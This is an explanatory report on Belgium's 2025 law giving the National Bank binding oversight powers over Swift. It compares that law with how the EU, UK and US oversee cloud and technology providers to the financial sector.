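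The bill also states, more bluntly, that voluntary oversight "had reached its limits for certain market infrastructures" (in translation). The sponsors were explaining why the ECB had adopted binding rules for the most important payment systems in 2014, and they applied the lesson to Swift only by analogy. They also cited Belgium's 2017 law on payment processors, which made some oversight standards enforceable without requiring a licence.

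### The path through parliament

Van den Heuvel and his co-sponsors introduced the bill on 18 December 2024. The ECB gave a formal opinion on the plan (CON/2025/1), but it had an interest in the outcome because it belonged to the group of overseers that wanted the law.

The finance committee of the Chamber of Representatives took up the bill on 21 January 2025. It asked for written opinions from the Council of State (which advises on draft legislation), the NBB, the finance ministry, the banking federation Febelfin, the campaign group FairFin and the economist Eric Dor. It heard from Swift on 18 February. The Council of State gave its opinion on 11 March, and the next day Van den Heuvel proposed 24 amendments in response. The committee's final text dates from 10 April, and the full Chamber adopted the law on 24 April.

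*Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025) records the committee's debate, in which several members were suspicious of the bill's origins. Vincent Van Quickenborne, a Flemish liberal, said it had started as a government bill and asked why the government had not introduced it. Lode Vereeck of the far-right Vlaams Belang asked who had really written it and what problem at Swift it was supposed to solve.

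The explanatory notes acknowledge technical support from Swift's overseers, and Van den Heuvel told the committee that he had consulted both the NBB and Swift's management at length. So both the authority that would hold the new powers and the company subject to them helped shape the text, which may explain why the law stays close to existing practice. Their involvement also made independent scrutiny by parliament more important.

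Van den Heuvel said he chose a private member's bill because it was more flexible and would meet the deadline. Swift had to change its statutes to comply, and its more than 2,300 shareholders needed time to study the changes before their annual meeting in the second quarter of 2025. The deadline turned out to be less strict than it had seemed. Swift told the committee that proposed changes to its statutes would follow by March 2026, and its shareholders approved the members of the new Supervisory Board that June.

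The committee also discussed whether to consult the Belgian data protection authority. Van den Heuvel thought this unnecessary because the bill complied with privacy rules, and warned that the authority was usually slow and would delay the bill. The committee asked other bodies for written opinions, but not the authority. This was a strange omission for a law about Swift, because Swift's worst public dispute had begun when central banks knew about a privacy problem and the privacy authorities did not.

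### What Swift told the committee

Nathan Van De Velde, Swift's general counsel, gave the bill measured support. He said that Swift understood the reasons for it and had known of the plan for some time. In his view, central banks had already overseen the company effectively for 20 years, and the bill would formalise and develop that oversight rather than respond to any recent event. He said the shareholders also understood the wish to hold Swift to the most demanding global standards, especially on risk management.

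Members asked him whether a law was necessary and what would happen without one. If the existing oversight was as effective as he said, the practical case for legislation was modest. The better argument was that a law would provide insurance, because informal oversight may work well for decades and still fail in a dispute where the company has a strong reason to refuse.

Swift had begun to change its board before the bill reached parliament. Under a chair appointed in 2023, the board had updated its rules on terms of office and conflicts of interest and set up a governance and nomination committee. It also planned to replace the 25-member board with a smaller Supervisory Board that would include independent directors. Van De Velde presented these changes as the board's own initiative, but also said that the NBB had regularly explained its main expectations to the board during the process,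 and that these were now in the bill. The law therefore probably influenced Swift before parliament passed it.

### One company above the threshold

The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), in the committee's text of 10 April, allows a provider to be classed as systemically important if it handled an average of at least a billion financial messages a year over the previous three calendar years (Article 5). Swift averaged 11.2 billion from 2021 to 2023, so its traffic would have to fall by more than 90% to drop below the threshold. The government can change the threshold on the NBB's advice. Van den Heuvel told the committee that Swift was the only company the law would affect in the current market.

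The main duties apply to a company above the threshold only if the NBB decides that it is systemically important and notifies it (Article 7). The NBB chooses when the designation takes effect, at least six months after the notice, which gives the company time to adapt. The NBB must then publish the company's name and that date on its website (Article 8).

The law covers only providers established in Belgium, so it doesn't apply to a foreign network that serves Belgian banks from abroad, whatever its size. Swift could in theory escape the law by moving its seat to another country. This would be a major step for a cooperative with thousands of users and shareholders, and the new host might pass a similar law, but the possibility gives Belgium a reason to use its powers carefully. Van den Heuvel stressed to the committee the importance of keeping Swift in Belgium.

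### Boards and the people on them

Much of the new law concerns how Swift governs itself. A designated company must have a Supervisory Board to oversee its managers and a Management Board to run it (Article 10). At least a third of the Supervisory Board's members, and no fewer than three, must be independent, including the chair (Article 11). An independent director must not have been one of Swift's top managers in the previous five years, on its staff in the previous three or in a significant business relationship with it in the previous year. Swift can depart from these tests if it gives good reasons and the NBB does not object. Nobody may serve on the Supervisory Board for more than twelve years (Article 12).

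The law requires the chair of Swift's new Supervisory Board to be independent. If the chair qualifies, five of the board's fifteen members are independent, which is exactly the minimum. Eleven members work for banks or sit on their boards, so at least one of the five independent members must do so too. The law does not generally rule this out, because its tests mostly concern ties to Swift and to companies in the same group. They therefore measure independence from Swift's management more than independence from the banks that own and use Swift.

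The NBB must approve the appointment of both boards' chairs, the chairs of the audit, risk and governance committees, and the heads of risk management and internal audit (Article 27). It assesses whether they have the necessary integrity and expertise. The Supervisory Board must agree before anyone removes the head of risk, compliance or internal audit, and Swift must inform the NBB in advance (Article 23). The overseers have long relied on Swift's internal auditors to find faults, and these rules make it harder for managers to dismiss the head of internal audit for reporting them.

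Article 30 requires Swift's written objectives to give high priority to safety and efficiency and to explicitly support financial stability and other public interests. This gives the NBB a legal ground to object if Swift's owners ignore the wider costs of a failure, although it does not require them to spend a particular amount.

### Capital, strategy and suppliers

Swift must have enough capital to keep the network running through operational, legal and business losses (Article 37). It must prepare a plan for recovering from such losses or closing its business in an orderly way. It must also hold liquid assets, funded by its own capital, that are enough to carry out the plan and worth at least six months of operating costs (Article 48). These rules are meant to give customers time to replace the network, which they could not do in a few weeks.

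Swift also needs the NBB's consent for strategic decisions (Article 39), including any that could significantly affect its risk profile. The blockchain-based ledger it announced in 2025 might have qualified if the rules had applied then. The NBB has two months to decide once it has a complete file. If it does not respond in time, Swift may go ahead. The NBB can refuse only if the decision would threaten Swift's compliance with the law, its sound management, the continuity of financial transactions or financial stability. It cannot reject a product just because it thinks customers do not need it.

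The rules on suppliers give the NBB more power than the overseers had in their 2023 review. Swift now needs the NBB's permission before it outsources critical or important messaging functions, and the NBB can attach conditions, including a plan for leaving the supplier (Article 41). Swift remains fully responsible for the outsourced work, and its contracts must oblige suppliers to cooperate with the NBB's requests and inspections. If Swift moved a critical function to a large cloud company, the NBB could therefore inspect the company's premises, but only if the company was willing to sign such a contract.

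### Testing and incidents

The rules on testing closely follow DORA. At least every three years, Swift must carry out a threat-led penetration test on the live systems behind its critical functions (Article 65). The NBB sets the framework for the test and confirms which functions it covers, so Swift cannot leave out a weak system without the NBB's agreement. Swift must then give the NBB a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. Before this law, the overseers had no legal power to require such a test.

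The law also requires a second processing site with a different risk profile (Article 60). Swift must test its continuity plan every year and aim to restore services as quickly as possible. The article on the continuity plan sets no maximum number of hours for an outage.

Swift must report every incident to the NBB, and major ones on the day they happen (Articles 68 and 69). Any unavailability of its services, however short, counts as major. Swift must later send a final report with the root cause, measures to prevent a repeat and a deadline for each measure. The old arrangement set no such legal deadlines.

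### Customers' security and conflicts between laws

Some less prominent articles deal with problems that the old oversight handled badly. Swift had enforced its Customer Security Programme mainly by threatening to report customers to their supervisors. Article 47 now requires Swift to give customers incentives, which may include financial penalties, to limit the risks they create for the network. Article 71 requires Swift to monitor continuously whether customers meet its published conditions for service, and to have procedures for suspending those that do not. These articles give the programme some legal support, but the law still does not require supervisors in other countries to act on the programme's data.

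Article 71 might also have mattered in 2018, had it been in force, when Swift suspended some Iranian banks under pressure from the United States. Under the article, Swift's conditions for service must not discriminate, and if it refuses a customer access it must give written reasons based on a general analysis of the risks. Swift could probably still have described the threat of US sanctions as a serious risk, so the rule might not have changed the outcome, but Swift would have had to explain its decision more fully.

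Article 46 requires Swift to identify and reduce risks from conflicts between the laws of the countries where it operates. The US Treasury's subpoenas, which the overseers considered outside their remit, created such a conflict. The NBB still has no power to interpret privacy law or decide which foreign orders Swift may obey, but it could now ask whether Swift has a plan for handling such orders and treat the lack of one as a breach.

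### Inspections, orders and fines

Chapters 8 to 10 contain the powers that the overseers had lacked. The table lists them in the order the NBB might use them against Swift once the designation is in effect.

| Articles | When the NBB can act | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 74–80 | At any time | Demand information, inspect Swift and its outsourcing suppliers, copy documents, interview managers and staff, and appoint experts at Swift's expense |
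| 82 | Swift breaks the law, risks breaking it within 12 months, or threatens the stability of transactions or the law's other aims | Set a deadline; until Swift solves the problem, make it retain profits, hold more capital, limit payments to shareholders, reduce risks (if necessary by transferring some or all of its business or network), report more often or publish information |
| 83–86 | Swift misses the deadline or disobeys those measures; immediately if the case is extremely urgent or serious enough | Appoint a special commissioner who must approve Swift's decisions, suspend or ban some or all of its business, replace its leaders, install temporary administrators, or call a shareholders' meeting and set the agenda |
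| 88–89 | Swift misses a deadline | Announce this publicly and impose a penalty of up to €50,000 a day, with a maximum of €2.5 million |
| 90 | Swift or a responsible person breaks the law | Impose a fine of up to 10% of Swift's net turnover in the previous year, or up to three times the profit made or loss avoided |
| 92 | The NBB has imposed penalties | Publish them on its website, unless this would endanger markets or a criminal investigation, or do disproportionate harm |

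The inspection powers cover the agendas and minutes of Swift's board and committee meetings. The overseers used to depend on Swift's cooperation to see these. If Swift obstructs an inspection or knowingly supplies false information, a separate provision on obstruction in the NBB's own statute applies.

Van Quickenborne reminded the committee that Swift had refused a request for information on transactions involving Russian institutions. The new powers do not give investigators a general right to such data. The NBB can ask for information to check compliance with the law or to protect the financial system. It can ask for information about individuals only to check compliance with the rules on Swift's organisation and managers, or if another law expressly allows it. If a central bank had unrestricted access to the messages, police and intelligence services could easily start asking it for data.

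Swift will find some threats in the table more believable than others. Suspending Swift's messaging business would cause the disaster that the oversight is supposed to prevent, so the NBB could hardly use that power except against a minor service. The daily penalty reaches its maximum after 50 days, and a large company might choose to pay it and delay an expensive repair. The fine based on turnover is more serious, but Swift is a cooperative owned by its customers, so banks around the world would bear much of the cost.

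The powers over individuals and decisions are probably more useful. A director who might lose their seat or pay a personal fine has a stronger reason to act than one who expects another critical letter. If Swift needs permission before it outsources a system, the NBB can insist on improvements without punishing anyone. An acting commissioner or administrator would follow the NBB's instructions, and a court could annul decisions that Swift made without the commissioner's approval.

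The law reduces the risk that fines will make Swift less frank, because the size of a fine depends partly on cooperation. Swift also has less to gain from concealing incidents, since it must report them all. Whether Swift remains as open as before will depend largely on how the NBB reacts to the first embarrassing report.

The public may learn a little more, because the NBB can now publish penalties and missed deadlines. Ordinary oversight remains secret. Swift commits a criminal offence if, without the NBB's consent, it reveals an inspection report that the NBB has marked confidential (Article 79). The law does not require regular published figures on how many recommendations Swift has completed.

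### A national power within an international group

The Act gives all these powers to the NBB. The other overseers, including the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, cannot give Swift orders under the Act and have no formal vote on whether the NBB should. Yet the sponsors expected the central banks to keep deciding by consensus, and Van den Heuvel presented the law as a safety net that would leave their way of working unchanged.

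Article 81 connects the national law to the international group by letting the NBB make non-binding cooperation agreements with central banks and authorities that have similar tasks in any country. Where such an agreement exists, the NBB must use its powers under the law to support the cooperation, and must consult the other participants before issuing regulations or general guidance under the law.

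The duty to consult covers general rules but not individual decisions. The NBB could therefore fine Swift or refuse a strategic decision without asking the other central banks first. It would still have strong reasons to consult them, because the oversight depends on their expertise and an order that the Federal Reserve openly opposed would put Swift in a very difficult position. But if the central banks could not agree, only the NBB's view would have legal force.

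The two-month limit for strategic decisions could make this problem concrete, because the overseers can no longer postpone a difficult disagreement for as long as they like, as they could under the old system. Suppose Swift wanted to move an important system to a foreign cloud company, and the NBB treated the plan as a strategic decision. If the overseers couldn't reach a common position within two months, the NBB would have to decide alone or let the deadline pass, which would give Swift its approval.

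If the other central banks want action and the NBB does not, they can press it in the Oversight Group and reasonably argue that, under Article 81, it should use its powers to support the group. But the article gives them no procedure for forcing it to act. The NBB's binding regulations also need approval by the King, in practice the Belgian government, while foreign central banks only have to be consulted.

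The law partly meets the IMF's 2018 recommendation that Belgium make it easier for the NBB to share information abroad. The NBB may pass confidential information to participants in the cooperation agreements, under conditions in its own statute, but it does not have to, so other central banks gain no right to demand documents. The provision covers central banks and authorities that oversee payment systems, so a bank supervisor that is neither does not seem to qualify. The old information gap between Swift's overseers and separate bank supervisors therefore largely remains.

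The NBB can still set expectations on subjects outside the law and ask Swift to meet them voluntarily. The law's sponsors placed the consensus among central banks in this informal part of the system. International oversight therefore still relies on trust, although courts and fines now back the oversight at national level.

### The position in December 2026

The law has been in force for eleven months, but only part of it has applied to Swift throughout. The general powers to demand information and carry out inspections cover every financial messaging provider in Belgium, so they have applied to Swift since 1 January 2026. The rules on boards, capital, strategic decisions and testing, and the orders and fines, apply only once a designation takes effect.

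In 2025 Goret and de Guzman reported that the NBB expected to designate Swift in 2026. Because of the six-month notice period, the designation could not take effect before July 2026. If the NBB sent its notice at the end of 2026, the full rules might not apply until mid-2027. The NBB's public list is the authoritative source for the date.

In October 2026, Swift announced new boards that follow the structure the law requires. It had planned this change since at least early 2025, so the boards show that Swift has prepared for designation but not that the designation has taken effect. Even if it took effect on the earliest possible date, the full powers would have applied for only about five months by early December, which is too short a time to tell whether they work better than persuasion.

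### A model for other laws

Van den Heuvel hoped that the bill would serve as a model for future laws that make oversight standards enforceable. Much of it would be easy to copy. The bill uses a measurable threshold to identify the company, gives the company a notice period to prepare, and imposes duties that draw on existing standards. The sponsors took most of the duties from nine of the international principles for market infrastructures and left out the principles on risks that Swift does not have. Another country could make a similar selection for a different kind of provider.

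The law's history is less encouraging for anyone hoping to rely on voluntary oversight. Swift was an unusually favourable case because its owners wanted a reliable network, its main customers had regulators of their own, and its managers had met the same central banks for decades. Its overseers still wanted legal powers, and overseers of a company with more varied customers and a stronger interest in profit would probably want them sooner.

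The earlier arrangement was still useful. It gave central banks access to Swift long before any parliament was ready to legislate, and what they learned helped them write a law that fitted the company. Starting with cooperation and adding legal powers later may be a sensible way to oversee a new kind of provider, as long as no serious dispute comes first. But a law can take years, even when the overseers come to support it and the company does not resist, as with Swift.

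The law also depended on Belgium, which wanted to keep Swift and protect its reputation as a financial centre. Other countries' central banks could help draft the rules but could not have imposed them on Swift's board. If another provider's home country cared more about the company's commercial success than about the risks to users abroad, foreign overseers might never get such a law.

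## How the EU, the UK and the US oversee cloud providers to finance

Swift's overseers got their law because Belgium was willing to pass it. The largest cloud companies are based in the United States, but the EU and the UK did not wait for Congress to act. Both passed laws that can apply to a provider when local banks, insurers and other financial firms use it. The United States relies on the Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, when banks mostly outsourced clerical work such as sorting cheques and keeping accounts.

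Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software that run in their own data centres. The largest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. A bank and its competitors might all use the same one for their customer apps, fraud checks and some of their records. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and nearly a third began with a failure at an outside supplier, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. The direct effect on customers was generally limited. The figure covers suppliers of every kind, so it is better evidence of finance's dependence on suppliers in general than of its dependence on the cloud.

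### How the EU decides which providers are critical

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, assigns oversight of critical technology providers to three agencies: the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA). They jointly designate which providers are critical to finance (Article 31, EUR-Lex).

The agencies have to apply four criteria. The first is how much harm a large-scale failure would do, given the number of financial firms that use the provider and the size of their assets. The second is how many customers are systemically important banks or similar institutions. The third is whether customers rely on the provider, directly or indirectly, for critical functions. If a Frankfurt bank buys software from a small company that runs it on Amazon's servers, the bank depends on Amazon too. The fourth is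 how hard the provider would be to replace, since moving a bank's data elsewhere can be slow, expensive and risky.

Every financial firm under DORA keeps a register of its technology contracts, and the EU agencies collected these registers to decide which providers to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Swift's overseers never needed to do this because they had only one company to consider.

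The agencies published their first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies: Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, Fidelity National Information Services, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. Only some are cloud companies in the usual sense. Equinix and InterXion run data centres, Orange and Deutsche Telekom are telecoms companies, and Bloomberg sells financial data.

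DORA requires the agencies to update the list every year. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (3 December 2026) still counted 19 providers on it, none of them a specialist AI developer.

A provider from outside the EU has to set up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of its designation. If it does not, financial firms in the EU may no longer use it. The ban applies to the financial firms because the EU cannot order an American company to open an office in Dublin. Many of the largest providers already had European subsidiaries, so the rule probably required little change from them.

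### A lead overseer chosen by the customers' balance sheets

Each critical provider has a lead overseer, as Swift does. The agencies add up the assets of all the financial firms that use a provider, and the agency responsible for the firms with the largest share takes the lead, regardless of where the provider has its seat. Banks have much bigger balance sheets than most other financial firms, so this rule favours the EBA. It became lead overseer for all 19 companies, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

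The advantage of choosing the lead overseer based on who a provider's customers are is that no member state has to oversee a company it also wants to keep as an employer and taxpayer, as Ireland might if it led the oversight of Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. The disadvantage is that the EBA has no powers under company law. It can assess how a provider organises its management of technology risk, but it cannot require independent directors or approve the head of internal audit, as the NBB will be able to do at Swift once the designation under the Belgian law takes effect.

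A joint examination team for each provider does much of the detailed work (Article 40). Its members come from the three agencies and from the national authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers. The country where the provider is established and the authority that applies the EU's general cybersecurity law to the provider may each send someone too. A member of the lead overseer's staff coordinates the team.

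This design fixes a weakness in Swift's arrangement, which has no group for bank supervisors. A German supervisor on the team for a cloud provider would learn about its controls firsthand and could use that knowledge when inspecting German banks. Supervisors outside the team also benefit, because the lead overseer must send its recommendations at once to the authorities of all the financial firms that use the provider.

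The law also creates an Oversight Forum, which is separate from the Swift body of the same name and has more influence. Its members are the heads of the three agencies and one senior official from each EU country. The ECB, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency attend as observers. The Forum recommends which providers to designate, reviews the results of oversight for all of them every year, and prepares common benchmarks. The lead overseer must consult the Forum before using its powers but is not legally required to follow its advice.

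DORA protects providers from conflicting instructions much as the NBB's single entry point protects Swift. The lead overseer drafts a yearly plan for each provider, and the provider has 15 days to comment on the draft. Once the plan is in place, national authorities may take measures concerning the provider only with the lead overseer's agreement (Article 33).

### From a request for documents to a suspended service

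If the EBA suspects that a cloud company's login system has a single point of failure that could lock out every European bank at once, it can first send a simple request for documents, which the company may refuse. If the company refuses, the EBA can make the request compulsory by formal decision (Article 37). It can also examine records, summon the company's representatives, and enter its offices and data centres.

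If the company still does not comply after at least 30 days, the EBA must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months (Article 35). For a company with yearly turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total, which is half a percent of a year's turnover. The maximum also depends on whose turnover counts, which could be disputed. The list names Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary rather than its American parent, and Article 35 refers only to the turnover of "the critical ICT third-party service provider".

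Suppose the EBA gets the documents and they confirm its suspicion. It drafts a recommendation that the company build a second, independent login system. Before issuing it, the EBA gives the company 30 days to describe how the change would affect customers outside finance, such as hospitals or shops. This step would make little sense for Swift, whose customers are nearly all financial institutions, but a cloud company may serve a whole economy from the same machines.

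After receiving the final recommendation, the company has 60 days to say that it will follow it or explain why not (Article 42). If it does not reply or its explanation is inadequate, the EBA must name it publicly unless publication would do disproportionate harm. The company faces no fine for rejecting the recommendation, because the daily penalties apply only if it refuses to supply information, accept an investigation or inspection, or report on what it has done about a recommendation.

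Authorities then put pressure on the provider through its customers. National authorities must tell banks about the risks identified in the recommendation, and the banks must take them into account. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it that an order may follow. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the bank to suspend all or part of its use of the service until the provider has dealt with the problem, and if necessary to end the contract.

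This threat may not be credible, because suspension could cause the outage that the law is meant to prevent if a bank runs its core systems with one provider. The supervisor has to consider this danger and give the bank time to carry out its exit plan, which would also give the provider time to wait for the supervisor to change its mind. If dozens of banks were in the same position, they could hardly all move at the same time.

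The threat of suspension is more useful when the suspension is narrow. DORA allows a partial suspension and covers the "deployment" of a service as well as its use. A supervisor could therefore stop a bank from moving a new payment system to the provider while leaving existing systems alone. The provider would lose future sales, the bank's customers would notice nothing, and the supervisor could repeat the order at other banks.

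Under DORA, overseers therefore depend on persuasion, though they have better access to information than Swift's overseers had before 2025. If a provider rejects a recommendation and national supervisors respond in different ways, the lead overseer can also try to persuade those supervisors by sending them a non-binding, non-public opinion.

### The first year of EU oversight

By the end of 2025, the agencies had set up examination teams and drafted plans for 2026, according to PwC Legal. They also prepared to charge the providers fees from 2026. DORA requires these fees to cover the full cost of oversight and to be proportionate to each provider's turnover.

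The NBB's Swift team follows one company, while the EBA leads the work on 19, though staff from national authorities share that work through the examination teams.

Officials discussed how the law was working at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026. Business Quarter's coverage of the event mentions no penalty or completed recommendation. This does not suggest that oversight is failing, because the oversight plans have been in force for less than a year. However, there is no public case yet of a hyperscaler changing something important because the EBA asked.

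The biggest doubt is still how far the EU's powers extend to American data centres. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports a concern that regulators might have limited control over cloud providers even with some of their EU subsidiaries on the list. DORA's text partly supports this concern. The lead overseer may inspect premises outside the EU only if the inspection is necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms, the provider consents, and the foreign country's authority has raised no objection (Article 36). Even then, its officials may not seal rooms or records, which they may do inside the EU.

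If the provider or the foreign authority refuses a visit, the EBA has to rely on the documents it has and record the consequences in its recommendations. If it said plainly that it could not check a data centre in Virginia, European banks might worry, and their supervisors would have to respond. This gives the provider a commercial reason to agree to a visit, but it would do little if the American authorities objected.

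### Why Swift is not on the EU's list

Swift has not been designated, though it looks like an obvious candidate because so many banks depend on it and could hardly replace it. This is probably because Article 31(8) exempts providers already subject to "oversight frameworks" that support certain tasks of Europe's central banks. Those tasks, set out in Article 127(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, include promoting the smooth operation of payment systems.

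The article does not name Swift, so applying it to Swift requires interpretation, but Swift fits the description closely. The NBB and the ECB both belong to the European System of Central Banks, and they oversee Swift because payment systems depend on it. The American and Japanese central banks also take part, but this does not change the purpose of the oversight. The article does not require a framework to be binding, though before 2026 a critic could have argued that a set of non-binding memoranda was too informal to count as one. The Belgian law has since weakened that objection.

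The exemption applies to the provider as a whole rather than to particular services. If Swift's ledger or other new products became important to banks, DORA's lead overseer would still have no role, even if those products had little to do with the messaging that originally justified central bank oversight. The exemption covers only designation, so a bank must still manage its own dependence on Swift.

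The EU accepts central bank oversight as a substitute for DORA. The exemption from DORA is a practical endorsement of the Swift arrangement, although it may also reflect a wish to respect the central banks' independence and avoid paying two sets of overseers for the same work.

### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, designates providers as critical by regulations under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). It usually acts on recommendations from three regulators, which then oversee the provider together. One is the Bank of England. Another is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The third, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), regulates how financial firms treat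 customers and markets.

A minister is more accountable to voters than an agency but may be more open to lobbying. A government that hopes a technology company will invest in Britain has a reason to delay designating it, and the regulators can only recommend designation. There was little evidence of such delay in the first year. The Treasury designated four cloud companies with effect from 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

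Five of the nine companies, or their groups, are also on the EU's list. One of the other four, Form3, provides payments technology and runs its services on several cloud providers so that a failure at one need not stop payments. Its reliability therefore depends partly on the kind of company that the Treasury designated in July.

A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Neither group of designated providers included a specialist AI developer.

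Unlike the EBA, the British regulators can make binding rules for providers and enforce them, as HM Treasury (2024) set out in its approach to designation. The rules took effect in January 2025 and apply to a company as soon as the Treasury designates it. Providers have to run scenario tests, assess themselves, and report incidents in phases to the regulators and the affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators can also require a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person.

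Under the Act, the regulators can direct a provider to do or stop doing something. If it breaks the rules, they can publicly censure it and can restrict or ban its services to financial firms. A ban would raise the same difficulty as a suspension in the EU. A direction to repair a particular system is more realistic, and the regulators could enforce it without going through the banks.

The regime covers only systemic services to UK finance, so it excludes failures in Amazon's shopping business and cloud services that no important bank uses. Designation does not give a company a licence or seal of approval, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Swift describes its own oversight in similar terms. Authorities have good reason to stress this, because banks might otherwise check their suppliers less carefully.

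The regulators have not yet decided who should pay for this oversight. They are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### The US Bank Service Company Act

The American law has no list of critical companies and no procedure for designating them. When a bank hires an outside company for services the Act covers, the bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

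This makes the Act broad in scope, since it covers a small data processor as well as Microsoft. In practice the three agencies choose the providers that matter most and often examine them together. They do not publish a full list of these companies, so outsiders cannot say which hyperscalers they regularly examine. One visit became public when The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had been to an Amazon facility in Virginia that April.

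The Act is old, which leaves some doubt about its scope. It lists tasks such as sorting cheques, calculating interest and preparing statements, then adds bookkeeping, accounting, statistical "or similar functions". Regulators have long read the list to include data processing. A cloud company could argue that renting out general-purpose servers is different, because the bank decides what to run on them. The Act probably does cover this, since the bank would otherwise need its own servers for the same work, but Congress could settle the matter more securely than an examiner can.

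The agencies can issue orders to carry out the Act and negotiate written agreements with providers. In 2013 Jack Henry & Associates, a large supplier of banking software, signed an agreement about its disaster recovery after Hurricane Sandy disrupted one of its centres. The agencies again have the most leverage through a provider's customers, since a bank remains responsible for outsourced work and its regulator can order it to fix the problem or find another supplier.

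The Act covers only companies that serve banks. It gives no similar power to the securities regulator or the states' insurance supervisors, so a cloud company that served only stock exchanges and insurers would fall outside it. DORA and the UK regime also cover providers to exchanges and insurers.

### One outage in three places

Suppose a large American cloud company installs a faulty update in Virginia that disables the system for checking the identities of its customers, including those in Europe. A bank in Frankfurt can no longer open its fraud-detection software, a bank in London loses its mobile app, and a bank in New York cannot reach its loan records. The company is on both the EU and UK lists, and American regulators examine its services to banks.

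The London regulators are the most likely to hear from the provider directly because, as a critical third party, it must send an early incident report to them and to the affected firms, then further reports as it learns more. The London bank also contacts its regulators, so they can compare the two accounts and will notice if the provider describes the fault as minor when several banks have lost their apps.

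In Frankfurt, supervisors mostly learn about an outage from the bank. The provider's contract requires it to help with the incident, and the bank reports the incident to the German supervisor, BaFin, if it counts as major. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after the bank noticed the problem. BaFin passes the report to the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, and shares the details with the EBA. DORA's chapter on critical providers does not require the provider to report the outage to the EBA unprompted, so the EBA has to ask. By then, it may already have received reports about the same fault from several countries.

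The New York bank sees the outage on its own screens and may also hear from the provider, which must notify affected banks as soon as possible if it expects the disruption to last four hours or more. Once the bank decides that the incident is serious enough to report, it has up to 36 hours to notify its regulator, the OCC. The three American agencies set these deadlines in a rule they adopted in 2021. An official in London could therefore have a report from the provider well before the OCC has one from the bank, even though the fault is in Virginia.

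On 14 January 2026, the three British regulators and the three EU agencies signed a memorandum on cooperation and information sharing (EBA, *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026). It applies during power outages and cyberattacks (A&O Shearman, *ESAs and UK regulators sign MoU on oversight*, 2026). The Bank of England could therefore pass the provider's early report to the EBA that afternoon. If the outage became severe enough, a separate EU framework for coordinating responses to systemic cyber incidents could bring in other authorities.

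No American agency signed the January memorandum, so it would not cover what the OCC shared with the EBA and the Bank of England in a serious crisis, or how quickly. The three have other contacts and would surely speak to one another. The OCC might also hold the most useful background, such as an earlier examination that had criticised the provider's testing of updates. American agencies give such reports to the provider's American bank customers under strict confidentiality rules. The bank in Frankfurt has no right to see them, even though it uses the same login system.

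After the outage, the EBA might want to interview engineers and examine records in Virginia to find out why the update failed. It could do so only if the provider consented and the American authorities did not object. It could instead ask the Luxembourg or Irish subsidiary for the records, but the subsidiary might have only the summary its parent had sent.

After a similar outage at Swift, the overseers would share information more simply, because all of it would pass through the NBB. The cloud regimes involve more bank supervisors, but each authority sees only one part of the provider's business. A bank in Dhaka or Lagos that used the same cloud provider would be no better off under either model, because its central bank takes part in neither.

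### The four arrangements compared

For Swift, the table assumes that the NBB's designation under the Belgian law has taken effect.

| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties | US: Bank Service Company Act | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | EU regulation, in application since January 2025 | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, with powers added in 2023 | Federal law of 1962, as amended | Belgian law of 2025, plus memoranda between central banks |
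| **Lead authority** | EBA for all 19 providers | Bank of England, PRA and FCA jointly; the Treasury designates | Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; no permanent lead in the Act | NBB |
| **Foreign participation** | All EU countries through the Oversight Forum; others through cooperation agreements | Information sharing with the EU agencies; no foreign vote | None under the Act | Eleven other central banks help decide; fifteen more join discussions |
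| **Reach over the provider** | Technology risks to EU financial firms; inspections abroad need consent | Systemic services to UK finance | Covered services performed for banks | The whole company, including its boards, capital and major strategic decisions |
| **Sanctions** | Daily penalties for withholding information or resisting inspection; public naming; suspension through customers | Directions, public censure, and limits or bans on supplying financial firms | Orders, written agreements and pressure through client banks | Orders, fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover, and replacement of managers |

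## Could one international group oversee the largest cloud providers?

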